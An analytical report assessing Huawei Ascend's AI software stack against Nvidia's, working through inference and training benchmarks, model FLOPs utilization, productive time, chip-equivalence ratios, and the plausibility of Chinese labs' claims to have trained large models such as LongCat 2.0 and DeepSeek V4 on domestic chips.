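M4, a model the Chinese lab MiniMax released in December 2026, is a good example. *全新模型发布 国产大模型迎来新突破* (中国宁波网, 2026) reports that it generates 1,589 tokens a second on each Ascend 950DT when users receive 100 tokens a second. The article puts this at three times the throughput of Nvidia's GB300, although the 950DT has 13% of the GB300's arithmetic and half its memory capacity. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports the claim as parity with the GB300. In either version, the Nvidia chip was running a different model, which the Chinese article names as Kimi K3.1.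 That article credits the advantage to M4's architecture. According to *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026), MiniMax's founder said that a redesign had made M4 55 times as efficient in two months. The redesign included an attention method that uses about 0.2% of the data. The obvious next test is to run M4 on a GB300, tuned with equal care.

Older comparisons have other weaknesses:

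- In 2025 Huawei reported that its 384-chip CloudMatrix system generated more text per unit of peak arithmetic than Nvidia's chips did. Dividing by arithmetic favours a chip that has little of it, since bandwidth is the usual limit. One Huawei scientist said the paper was meant "to build confidence within the domestic technology ecosystem", Tom's Hardware reported.
- Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek research suggests Huawei's Ascend 910C delivers 60% of Nvidia H100* helped to spread a figure that people still quote. xpu.pub's *Huawei Ascend 910* notes that the original reports have since disappeared and that details of the test are unavailable. It also finds 60% to be in line with the two chips' relative peak rates. If so, software explains none of the gap, and not the half that McGuire's figures imply.
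- *Bandwidth-Aware LLM Inference on Heterogeneous Many-Core Supercomputers* (2026) compares the MT-3000, a Chinese supercomputer processor, with Nvidia's V100S and A800. The Nvidia setups ran out of memory on a model with 70 billion weights. At 2 bytes each, those weights need 140 GB, and an A800 has 80 GB, so this result reflects memory capacity and says little about software.

DeepSeek's own service is stronger evidence that Ascend is fast enough to use. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that DeepSeek already handles substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on the Ascend 950. Over two hours, each user received about 138 tokens a second, and the median wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, with prompts that averaged 98,000 tokens. Most of those prompt tokens were already cached from earlier requests, so dividing the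 prompt length by the wait, which gives about 350,000 tokens a second, overstates the processing speed. DeepSeek gave no Nvidia figures, but the code it released also runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so anyone with access to both could make the comparison.

Speed results also go out of date quickly. When V4 Pro came out, AMD's MI355X could run it, but each user got only one or two tokens a second. Shan and colleagues measured a more than hundredfold improvement over the next 26 days, which came mostly from AMD's engineers replacing PyTorch's slow fallback code with proper kernels. Nvidia's B200 also improved, by about 1.7 times in six weeks. A July test of Ascend software may badly understate what the software can do in December, and any Nvidia result used for comparison needs to be just as recent.

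### New architectures, launch-day support and developer counts

DeepSeek's V4 was a test of how well chip software could adapt, because the model introduced new forms of attention. Chow and Chen reported that Huawei announced "day zero" support on its newest chips hours after V4's release in April 2026. Several other Chinese chip makers also supported it on launch day, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Huawei listed V4-Flash as supported on its A2 and A3 systems, which use 910-series chips, but in July Yu still needed patches to run it on 910 chips.

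Shan and colleagues reached a much more favourable view of Huawei's software. They found that only CUDA and CANN had working, optimized support for DeepSeek's V4 on launch day, whereas only CUDA had worked for the previous generation, V3 and R1. They examined V4-Flash on the newer 950DT, in a 16-way setup that Huawei had prepared. The field study used the older chip, split the models differently and added images. Both accounts can be right, because the software worked well in the setup Huawei had prepared and broke when a user departed from it.

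Launch-day support is also weak evidence of how well the stack works without the vendor's help. DeepSeek had designed V4 partly for Ascend and served some of its own customers on Huawei chips from the first day, so the adaptation must have begun well before the release. A stricter test would be to give an outside team a model whose developers had no contact with Huawei and count the days until it ran correctly at a reasonable speed. Huawei was far from passing such a test in early 2025. According to McMahon, it sent teams of engineers to Baidu, iFlytek and Tencent to help move their training code. By contrast, Nvidia assigned one support engineer to the analysts testing its H100 and H200 for training, and they barely needed the help.

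An outside team also needs a quick way to write new kernels. Many developers use Triton, a language that lets them write a kernel without controlling every detail of the chip. *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) found that Triton's matrix kernels ran far slower on the Ascend 910B than those in Huawei's own library. Developers who want speed on that chip still have to write lower-level code or wait for Huawei to write the kernel. DeepSeek released Ascend versions of its kernel tools in September 2026, which may make this easier.

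*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) already calls Huawei's ecosystem "mature and well developed", but it also points out that Huawei relies on DeepSeek's models and engineers to make its hardware useful for frontier work. That dependence matters when judging whether thousands of ordinary companies will leave CUDA, because the experience of a single outside developer with a deadline is then better evidence than DeepSeek's. For estimating what China's best labs can do, it is enough that the stack works for DeepSeek and Huawei.

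Whether people get their problems solved without the vendor is better evidence on that second question than the number of registered developers. Registration is often free, and an employer or university may require it. When McMahon checked in 2025, the latest posts on Huawei's CANN developer pages were from January, while Nvidia's forum had active threads from the previous few days. An intern who worked with the 910B wrote that solutions were hard to find online and that some problems needed help from Huawei's staff. A current check would sample recent questions and record how many received a working answer, how quickly, and from whom. It would also count the bug fixes written by people outside Huawei.

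### Post-training and pre-training

The natural test for post-training is to run a published reinforcement learning recipe on both chips and compare how fast the model improves and how well it performs in the end. The tester should also check that the serving code and the training code assign nearly the same probabilities to the same text, because a kernel that is good enough for a chatbot may be unsuitable for reinforcement learning. To address this problem, DeepSeek wrote kernels that give identical results however many requests the chip processes together, and according to Shan and colleagues it accepted some loss of speed for this.

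Small runs on Huawei's Ascend chips have worked for some time. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), researchers trained a Huawei Pangu model with 7 billion weights to reason more briefly without losing accuracy on school maths problems. They used eight 910B chips, switched off PyTorch's compiler and changed the model's code to suit the serving engine. Since each chip held the whole model, the run did not test how well the software splits a model across chips.

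In June 2026, a team led by Huawei made a much larger claim, reporting that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Ascend 910C chips. Tom's Hardware called this a genuine result for the platform but noted that the team had published no benchmarks, so readers cannot tell whether the model improved. China Research Collective's *Huawei Ascend CloudMatrix 384 Supernode* describes what appears to be the same run and reports that it completed more than 1,500 steps without interruption. If each step took a minute, that would be about a day.

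Pre-training is harder partly because failures become more frequent as chips are added. Suppose each chip, together with its software, fails once in 50,000 hours. A machine with 16 chips would fail about every 130 days, and a cluster of 10,000 would fail every five hours, or about 100 times in three weeks. A test on one machine can't show how the software handles such frequent failures. The kernel faults in the field study were tolerable in a service that could restart itself, but in a large training run each one could stop thousands of chips.

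Tom's Hardware lists unstable performance, slow links between chips and gaps in CANN among the reported causes of DeepSeek's failed R2 run on Ascend. Only some of these are software problems, and the failed run doesn't show how much they contributed. *MindVL* (2025) describes the same mix of software and hardware problems in training a model for text and images. Simple ports of CUDA frameworks were costly and slow, so the team built its own framework, but the chips' limited memory and slow connections remained.

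To count as a pass, a pre-training report should give the number of chips, the elapsed time, every restart and the work lost at each one. It should also compare the model's learning curve with that of a similar run on Nvidia chips, and say how many of the vendor's engineers were on site.

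## From chip specifications to effective compute

Even a cluster whose software passes all six tests delivers far less computing than its chips' specifications suggest. An analyst can estimate what it delivers by multiplying four numbers:

effective compute = number of chips × peak rate × MFU × productive time

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) is the share of the chips' peak throughput that goes into the model's own calculations while training is running. Productive time is the share of elapsed time that brings lasting progress. The length of a training run is the number of operations it needs divided by the product of the chips' combined peak throughput, MFU and productive time.

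Suppose 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 800 trillion operations a second, are used for a training run of 10²⁵ operations. A run of that size is realistic. Training takes about six operations per weight for every token, so Huawei's Pangu Ultra, with 135 billion weights and 13.2 trillion training tokens, needed about 1.07 × 10²⁵ operations.

| | Weaker software | Better software |
|---|---|---|
| Combined peak, operations per second | 8 × 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁸ |
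| MFU | 30% | 45% |
| Productive time | 60% | 90% |
| Effective compute, operations per second | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 3.24 × 10¹⁸ |
| Length of the run | 80 days | 36 days |

Both columns use the same chips. Better software raises MFU and productive time by a factor of 1.5 each, which multiplies effective compute by 2.25. This factor of 2.25 is the software multiplier.

### What software can change

A chip has a different peak rate for each number format. Software can't raise these peaks, but it determines which format is used. Most training used to run on 16-bit numbers (BF16). Many labs now use 8-bit numbers (FP8), which Nvidia's recent chips process about twice as fast.

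The chip has to support the format in hardware. Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that fast FP8 arithmetic needs an Ada, Hopper or later chip, and 4-bit arithmetic needs Blackwell. Huawei's 910C does not support FP8 natively (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, 2026), but the newer 950 series does. DeepSeek trains in FP8, so it has had to convert its models to an 8-bit integer format to run them on the 910C.

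If the chips in the example had an FP8 mode twice as fast, and engineers could move 80% of the arithmetic into it, the arithmetic would take 60% as long and the 80-day run would shrink to 48 days at best. The gain requires FP8 hardware, and it would be smaller in practice because communication doesn't speed up as much and some sensitive steps have to stay in higher precision.

MFU depends mostly on software, but memory and the links between chips limit it. A chip with little memory can't keep all the intermediate results that training needs later, so it has to recalculate some of them. Productive time also depends on both hardware and software, since hardware faults stop the run and software determines how quickly it resumes.

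### Measured MFU on Ascend and Nvidia chips

The best-documented large runs on Ascend come from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, describes a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. The team trained it on 8,192 Ascend chips with 64 GB of memory each and raised MFU from about 43% to over 52%. Huawei calls this a 9% relative improvement, but it is a gain of nine percentage points, or a relative improvement of 21%.

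One earlier step shows how much scheduling alone can matter. The team split the model into eight stages on different chips, which pass small batches of text along like an assembly line. Some chips are idle while the line fills and empties. With *p* stages and *n* batches, the idle share is (*p* − 1) / (*p* − 1 + *n*), so with eight stages and 16 batches the chips are idle 7/23, or 30%, of the time. The team then gave each chip six smaller groups of layers from different parts of the model, which in effect multiplies *n* by six. The idle share fell to 7/103, or 6.8%, so the chips were busy 93% of the time instead of 70%, a gain of a third without any change to the hardware.

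Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently, because the sub-networks that a token needs often sit on other chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), from the same team, reports 30.0% MFU on about 6,000 Ascend chips for a model with 718 billion weights, of which 39 billion are active for each token. The starting point was 18.9% on about 4,000 chips. The gains came from four groups of changes:

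| Change | What it does | Cumulative gain in MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Selective recomputation and swapping | Recalculates only cheap intermediate results and parks others in the server's memory | 15.8% |
| Overlap | Sends data between chips while they calculate | 28.6% |
| Host optimization | Stops the server's ordinary processor from keeping the chips waiting | 49.2% |
| Fused operators | Combines small operations into single kernels | 58.7% |

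*Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports a 35% gain for a smaller model from many of the same methods.

*ForgeTrain* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two vendors more closely, though at a very small scale. In it, AI agents wrote a separate training program for each combination of model and chip, and each program was compared with the standard framework, which is Megatron-LM on Nvidia and MindSpeed on Ascend. For the same one-billion-weight model, the agents' programs raised MFU from 48.5% to 50.8% on two H100s and from 40.2% to 46.4% on two Ascend 910s, shrinking the gap between the vendors from about eight percentage points to four. The Ascend programs overtook the standard software after three to five rounds of work, compared with roughly 12 to 20 on the H100, which suggests that there were more easy improvements left to make in Huawei's framework.

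The AI-written program ran faster without breaking training. In a longer run on 32 Ascends, it and MindSpeed finished with almost identical training losses, 1.3227 and 1.3226. But its MFU in that run was only 37.0%, compared with 33.6% for MindSpeed, so the two-chip result is weak evidence of how the program would perform on thousands of chips.

A large recent run on Nvidia's chips had a lower reported MFU than any of these. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes pre-training a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion weights, 23.4 billion of them active, on 6,144 GB300s. MFU was 21% when the run was going smoothly but averaged 18%, because the chips took a while to return to full speed after each restart.

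### Why a higher MFU may not mean better software

Pangu Ultra MoE's 30% and Beam's 21% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't establish an advantage for Huawei's software.

The choice of peak throughput can change a chip's calculated utilization by a factor of two. Nvidia's engineers trained DeepSeek-V3 in FP8 at 1,233 trillion operations a second per GB300. Reflection divides by the chip's 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion, which gives a utilization of 55% for Nvidia's run. Dividing by an FP8 peak twice as high gives 27%.

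The word "chip" can be ambiguous. The training logs in *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) imply a peak of about 353 trillion operations a second per chip on Huawei's A3 systems, less than half of what McGuire's comparison with the H100 implies for a 910C. This is probably because a 910C contains two processors and the software lists each one as a separate device. If so, multiplying the number of devices by the peak of the whole package would count the hardware twice.

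Teams also count the model's operations differently. The shortcut of six operations per weight leaves out attention, which takes more operations as the text gets longer. In a MiniCPM model with half a billion weights that He and colleagues tested, attention accounted for 18.8% of the operations. They calculated an MFU of 41.7% for one H100 run with attention included; without it, the figure would be 34%. Reflection left attention out, which changed the result by only about 2% in pre-training. In later training on very long texts, Beam's MFU fell to 7.7%, but part of that fall must come from uncounted attention.

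Huawei's reported 30% MFU for Pangu Ultra MoE is hard to reproduce with the shortcut of counting six operations per active weight for each token. The cluster processed 1.46 million tokens a second, which with 39 billion active weights comes to about 57 trillion operations a second per chip. That is 30% of the peak only if the peak is 190 trillion. Against the 353 trillion in the A3 logs, MFU would be 16%. The run used older chips, and Huawei probably counted attention and an extra prediction layer, so the true figure on Reflection's method is likely between 16% and 30%, and may well be close to Beam's.

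Recomputation can also distort comparisons. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so a training step has three units of necessary work. If the chip has too little memory and repeats the whole forward pass, it does four units. For the same performance, a team that counts all four can report 40% utilization, while a team that counts only the necessary three reports 30%. Reflection excludes recomputation, and its pre-training run didn't need any.

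The type of model matters even more. On H100s, the standard framework in He and colleagues' tests reached 48.7% for a dense model with 8 billion weights and 23.5% for a mixture-of-experts model. Huawei's two Pangu results show a similar drop, from 52% to 30%. Most leading Chinese labs train mixture-of-experts models, so applying the 52% figure to them would greatly overestimate their computing power.

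Finally, companies report the runs that went well. DeepSeek, for example, never published an MFU for its failed attempt to train R2 on Ascend. Huawei also used a simulator to choose Pangu Ultra MoE's design from about 10,000 candidates, selecting for speed on its own chips, so an outside lab that brings a model designed for Nvidia should expect an MFU below 30%. Nvidia's figure of 1,233 trillion also overstates performance in real training, because the engineers forced the model to spread its tokens evenly over the experts, which doesn't happen in real training.

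Weak baselines can make software improvements look larger than they are. In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent tune two frameworks for the same model on the same 16 Nvidia A100s, both using CUDA. After 15 attempts each, Megatron-LM took 0.44 seconds per training step and TorchTitan took 1.50, a 3.4-fold difference. Someone who had compared a tuned Megatron-LM on one chip with TorchTitan on another might have attributed this difference to the chips.

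### Productive time

Reflection gives an unusually full account of the time it lost. During the 21.9-day run, training recovered from 103 interruptions, about one every five hours. The cluster spent 77% of the time on training progress that was kept. Half the restarts took less than 9.7 minutes to reach the first new training step, and 103 restarts of that length would total only 17 hours. Most of the lost time must therefore have come from repeated work, longer outages and the 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else.

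Before the last fifth of the training steps, Reflection relaunched the run with better fault detection, different alert thresholds and a new schedule for saving progress. The share of time spent productively rose from 73.2% to 92.3%, a factor of 1.26, though none of these changes makes a kernel faster.

These numbers can also be used to check the formula. Beam's 23.4 billion active weights and 23.8 trillion tokens require about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With 6,144 chips, a peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second per chip, 18% MFU and 77% productive time, the run should take about 20 days, which is close to the actual 21.9. Using 21% MFU would give 17 days, because that figure excludes the slow periods after restarts. Reflection counts those periods as productive time, so an analyst has to combine the 77% with the 18% MFU, which includes them.

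Nobody has published a comparable account for a large Ascend cluster. Huawei says it has cut daily training failures by 70% and improved hardware utilization by 1.5 times, but Tech Buzz China and Cunningham note that it gives no baseline for either. In their model, they assume productive time of 40% to 75%. With the other numbers in the worked example unchanged, the run would take 64 days at 75% and 121 days at 40%. Productive time is the least certain of the inputs that software affects, and it gets much less attention than MFU.

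### How large the software multiplier can be

The improvements that these teams measured are mostly smaller than the 2.25 in the worked example:

| Improvement | Before | After | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFU, one-billion-weight model on two Ascends | 40.2% | 46.4% | 1.15 |
| MFU, Pangu Ultra | 43% | 52% | 1.21 |
| Productive time, Beam | 73.2% | 92.3% | 1.26 |
| MFU, Pangu Ultra MoE | 18.9% | 30.0% | 1.59 |
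| Worked example, MFU × productive time | 18% | 40.5% | 2.25 |

The two largest measured gains multiply to 2.0, so a combined gain of 2.25 is toward the high end, though possible for a cluster that starts out performing poorly.

The improved cluster in the example cannot gain another factor of 2.25, because it already turns 40.5% of its theoretical capacity into lasting progress and would have to reach 91%. In He and colleagues' tests, the fastest matrix-multiplication kernels reached 83% of an H100's peak, and attention kernels reached less than 50%. Matrix multiplication also took up only 56% of the chip's computing time in a training step. About a quarter went to simple element-by-element work, which uses the memory heavily but leaves the matrix units idle. This is why well-tuned dense training tends to stop at around 50% MFU.

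A forecast of further gains depends on the starting point as much as the ceiling. Huawei made its 59% improvement in 2025, and a lab that already uses that software can't gain it again. Suppose a Chinese lab trains a mixture-of-experts model at 30% MFU with 75% productive time. A generous ceiling combines Beam's 92% productive time with 37% MFU, which Nvidia's engineers reached for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s if one divides their FP8 speed by the 16-bit peak. The remaining multiplier is then about 1.5, or 2.8 if the lab's productive time is really 40%. Most of the uncertainty in the multiplier therefore comes from how often Ascend clusters fail and how fast they recover, which outsiders can't see.

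Higher MFU in China also doesn't automatically narrow the gap with the United States. Beam turned about 14% of its cluster's peak into lasting progress, so users of Nvidia chips can also have a lot of room to improve. AI agents that write training software help both sides, although they helped Ascend more in He and colleagues' tests. In one test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 wrote a program for training a very small model on two Ascends that reached 24.9% MFU, compared with 23.0% for the standard software. Chinese companies therefore would not need access to American AI to use the method.

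### Why there is no single exchange rate between chips

Analysts often want to know how many Nvidia chips a given number of Huawei's Ascend chips is equivalent to. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors at a July 2026 meeting that about 16,000 Huawei chips were equivalent to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham tested this four-to-one claim against specifications, benchmarks and their own model, and found it reasonable for inference but far too favourable to Huawei for training.

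| What the chips are compared on | Ascends needed to match one GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Peak arithmetic in the same format | about 5 |
| Delivered inference | 3 to 5 |
| Delivered training | 8 to 10 |

The first two rows, which refer to the Ascend 950DT and come from specifications, explain most of the third. Memory bandwidth limits text generation, which the GB300 does only twice as fast as the Ascend. Arithmetic speed limits the processing of long prompts, which the GB300 does five times as fast. If an Ascend spends half its time on each task, a GB300 needs a quarter of the Ascend's total time to generate the same text and a tenth to process the same prompts. It finishes in 35% of the time, so it does the work of 2.9 Ascends. The much more detailed model in the article gives 2.9 to 3.3 for the 950DT.

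The upper end of the range comes from a rougher comparison. In the InferenceX benchmark, a rack of 72 GB300s had a capacity of about 79 billion tokens a day, or 1.1 billion per chip. In the model, each Ascend had a capacity of 430 million in theory, and 190 to 300 million after deductions for downtime and uneven demand. This compares a measured Nvidia result with a modelled Ascend one, and the benchmark used shorter prompts and software tuned for Nvidia. The ratio is probably closer to three for a service that engineers have adapted to the 950DT.

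The article estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as a GB300, while the older 910C uses roughly three times as much as the 950DT. Bruegel's estimate that Huawei's systems use two to four times as much energy may therefore be out of date for inference on the newest chips.

The training estimate deserves more suspicion. The GB300 has five times the peak arithmetic throughput of the Ascend 950DT, so a ratio of eight to ten means that it also turns 1.6 to 2 times as large a share of its peak into training progress. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham took the Ascend's 30% MFU from Pangu Ultra MoE and deducted for failures and delays. They estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days (range 33 to 146) for a run of 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, and say that 50,000 GB300s could "theoretically" do it in around five days.

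To finish in five days, every GB300 would have to average 1,100 trillion useful operations a second, including time lost to failures. That is close to Nvidia's own benchmark with forced balancing. Beam averaged about 310 trillion over its whole run. At that rate the GB300s would need 18 days, and each would be worth fewer than three Ascends. Three is too low as a general figure, because Beam trained in 16-bit and a leading American lab using FP8 should do considerably better. But the estimate of eight to ten Ascends per GB300 assumes nearly ideal software for the GB300s and ordinary software for the Ascends. If the software were equally good for both, the ratio would be about five, and improvements in CANN could push it lower only if Nvidia's users fell behind in software.

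The number format can change which Huawei chip looks better. In 16-bit arithmetic, the article equates 16,000 of the older 910Cs with 5,000 to 5,500 Blackwell chips, or about three 910Cs per Blackwell, compared with 4.5 to 5.1 of the newer 950s. A lab that trains in FP8 would still prefer the 950, because the 910C can't do FP8 arithmetic natively.

A chip's value also depends on the chips it works with, which matters in China because many companies own a mixture. In *HAPMoE*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models on clusters that combined Nvidia H800s, Ascend 910Bs and AMD MI300Xs. Their planning software gives each type of chip a share of the model that suits its speed, and raised MFU by a factor of about 1.7 on average over an existing framework for mixed clusters. When they split the model evenly instead on a cluster of 16 H800s and 16 Ascends, throughput fell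 by 38% because the H800s had to wait for the slower chips. They tested clusters of at most 32 chips, and expect larger ones to suffer more from network congestion and failures.

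## Checking claims that large models were trained on Chinese chips

Chinese companies regularly announce that they have trained a model on domestic chips, and outsiders almost never get to see the cluster. But a real training run has to obey the effective-compute formula, so an analyst can at least check whether the announced numbers fit together. Five questions, asked in this order, sort out most claims:

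1. Which phase does the claim cover? People use "training" for pre-training, for post-training and for a few days of fine-tuning, and these jobs can differ in size by a factor of a hundred.
2. How many chips did the run use, and of which type? A count without a type can be wrong by a factor of two, because Huawei's 910C contains two processors.
3. How long did the run last?
4. Who says so, and what do they gain from it?
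5. Does the arithmetic fit? The answers to the other questions supply the inputs.

### LongCat 2.0: the size of the job

Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0 on 30 June 2026. Two weeks earlier, Shen (2026) had written in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* that none of China's top models were known to have been pre-trained on domestic chips. The claim that LongCat was pre-trained on such chips is the largest of its kind so far.

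The main source is Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, which describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion weights, about 48 billion of them active for each token, trained on more than 35 trillion tokens. Meituan writes that it used "AI ASIC superpods", meaning large groups of tightly linked AI chips, for deployment and for the full training run, so the claim includes pre-training.

Meituan's description of the final training run doesn't necessarily cover the research that came before it. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a project's total computing. Meituan has also had access to Nvidia chips. *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes serving the company's previous large model on H800s. Meituan's engineers could have tested designs for LongCat 2.0 on Nvidia hardware and still have described the final run accurately.

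At six operations per active weight for every token, the run needed

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about three times as much as Reflection's Beam. An analyst who mistakenly used all 1.6 trillion weights would get 3.4 × 10²⁶, which is 33 times too high. Smaller uncertainties remain. According to *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布* (杨, 2026), a report of the launch statement, LongCat uses between 33 and 56 billion weights depending on the token. That article and *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练* (王, 2026) both give the training data as more than 30 trillion tokens. With 30 trillion tokens, the total falls to 8.6 × 10²⁴. The shortcut also leaves out attention, which would raise the total.

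### LongCat 2.0: chip-days and the length of the run

A chip-day is one chip working for one day. To convert operations into chip-days, suppose that each chip has a peak of 353 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the figure that Huawei's training logs imply for one Ascend processor, and that MFU is 30%, as Huawei reported for Pangu Ultra MoE. If nothing ever failed, each chip would then do 9.2 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a day, and the run would take 1.1 million chip-days. Failures and restarts make it longer:

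| Productive time | Chip-days needed | Length of the run on 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.5 million | 29 days |
| 60% | 1.8 million | 37 days |
| 40% | 2.8 million | 55 days |

With much the same method, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham get 1.7 million chip-days and about 33 days.

杨 reports a steady rate of more than 1 trillion tokens a day, at which training on 35 trillion tokens would take at most 35 days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a third-party summary that marks the figures as unverified, gives the length of the run as "more than a month". These figures fit together well, which makes the claim plausible. They don't prove it, because the token count, daily rate and length all come from Meituan, and a company inventing a run could make its figures match.

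The arithmetic is more decisive when the numbers don't fit, and it reveals two mistakes in accounts of this run. One is in the model card, which originally put pre-training at "millions of accelerator-hours". Even with 10 million hours, each chip would have had to average 280 trillion useful operations a second, or 79% of its peak, which nobody achieves in training. The 1.8 million chip-days in the table equal 44 million hours. A later copy of the card says accelerator-days, which is reasonable.

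The other mistake is in a quotation. *Meituan debuts China's biggest AI model trained on local chips* (Shen, 2026) quotes the company as saying it used "tens of thousands of AI ASIC superpods". If a superpod has 384 chips, as Huawei's CloudMatrix does, 10,000 of them would contain 3.8 million chips. Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's total output for 2025 and 2026 add up to only 2.3 million. Meituan must have meant tens of thousands of chips.

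Sources disagree even about where the figure of 50,000 chips came from. xyzlabs, in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, says that Meituan's official material doesn't state a total and that "50,000 Ascend 910C" comes from Chinese media and guesswork. The model card gives no number, but 杨 and 王 both attribute the figure of 50,000 domestic chips to Meituan's launch announcement. The number is therefore probably official, but the chip's name, Ascend 910C, is not.

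### How the memory limit narrows down the chip

Two disclosures by Meituan help to identify the chips. Shen reports that Meituan said in a WeChat post that it had used HCCL, Huawei's communication library, to make training more stable. According to Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory became the main bottleneck.

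| Chip | Memory | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 64 GB | Yes |
| Ascend 910C, counted as one chip | 128 GB | No |
| Ascend 910C, counted as two processors | 64 GB each | Yes |
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | No |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | No, and Huawei planned it for late 2026 |
| Hygon K100 | 64 GB | The memory fits, but HCCL is Huawei's software |

The figures for the two 950s come from Epoch AI. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) describes the 910C as a dual-die chip, and Huawei's software seems to list the two halves as separate devices. An engineer using a 910C cluster would therefore run out of memory at 64 GB per device and could truthfully complain of having less memory than on an H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham instead treat the 910C as one chip with 128 GB, which is why they conclude that Meituan used chips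 of the 910B class.

The cluster's layout also suggests that the chips are 910Cs. Meituan's superpods contain up to 48 machines, which would hold 384 chips at eight per machine. SemiAnalysis describes Huawei's CloudMatrix system as a unit of 384 910Cs. This match is circumstantial evidence, but it makes the 910C the more likely chip.

The "50,000 chips" could therefore be 50,000 complete 910Cs or only 25,000. One trillion tokens a day works out at 67 trillion useful operations a second for each of 50,000 chips. That is 19% of peak if Meituan counted single processors, but only 9% if it counted complete 910Cs, which have a peak of about 780 trillion by SemiAnalysis's figures. Beam averaged 18% on Nvidia chips, and Huawei has reported higher rates on its own chips, so 19% seems much more likely. But 9% can't be ruled out, so any estimate of Meituan's hardware based on LongCat should allow for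 both counts.

### What Meituan did not disclose

Meituan has published relative improvements, but not the exact length of the run, its MFU, how often the cluster failed or how much time went into recovery. According to 杨, the LongCat team cut the average daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised MFU by "1.5 倍", which can mean either 1.5 or 2.5 times the old value. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham attribute the same two figures to Huawei, also without a baseline. Meituan presents them as its own results in its launch statement, so the two accounts shouldn't be counted as separate improvements.

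The model card also reports "no rollbacks or irrecoverable loss spikes". A rollback means returning to an earlier saved copy of the model because its learning has gone wrong, so the claim does not cover restarts after chip failures, which must have happened often. At the per-chip interruption rate of Beam's much smaller cluster, a cluster of 50,000 chips would be interrupted every 38 minutes. If each recovery took ten minutes, as about half of Beam's did, the cluster would lose a quarter of its time to recovery alone.

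Meituan says it handled this with automatic recovery and software that lets the run continue on more or fewer chips. This could have kept the losses down, but we would need a log of interruptions to know by how much. For LongCat-Flash, which it trained on 20 trillion tokens within 30 days, the company reported 98.48% "time availability" (*LongCat-Flash Technical Report*). It gives no equivalent figure for LongCat 2.0, possibly because the number was worse.

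LongCat is still strong evidence. Meituan buys chips rather than sells them, so it has less reason than Huawei to exaggerate their quality, although it does gain political goodwill from using them. Its engineering account is also what one would expect from people struggling with this hardware. Tabbit lists software that moves data out of a chip's memory when the memory is full, checks for bits that flip by accident, and calculations arranged to give identical results every time. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, so a cluster of 50,000 was well within reach. It is reasonable to believe that Meituan pre-trained a model of this size on Huawei chips in somewhat more than a month, but how efficiently it did so is much less certain.

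### DeepSeek: R2's failure and V4's undisclosed chips

DeepSeek's case is harder to check because the company has said little about its training hardware. Its reported failure to train R2 on Ascend chips in 2025, even with help from Huawei's engineers, is the best-known setback for Chinese chips. DeepSeek has not published how many chips it used or how long the attempt lasted.

Huawei trained its own Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascends in 2025, so Ascend clusters could do pre-training that year, at least when Huawei's own staff ran them and had designed the model to suit the chips. R2's failure showed that an excellent outside lab couldn't yet do the same with a model it had designed itself. LongCat is important because its developer, Meituan, is also an outside company, so R2 is now mainly of historical interest.

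DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. Quartz (2026) gives V4-Pro 1.6 trillion weights, with 49 billion active, and V4-Flash 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek had tuned the models for inference on Ascend, and some headlines treated this as proof that it had trained them there. The statements about training are much narrower:

- Huawei said that its chips did part of V4-Flash's training, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. It didn't say which part.
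- DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.
- Shen writes that V4-Pro used domestic chips only for inference.
- US officials have said that DeepSeek trained V4 on banned Nvidia chips.

These could all be true if DeepSeek pre-trained both models on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for some of Flash's post-training. Huawei's wording supports this reading. It claimed only part of the smaller model's training, and a company that sells AI chips would surely have announced it if DeepSeek had pre-trained its flagship on them.

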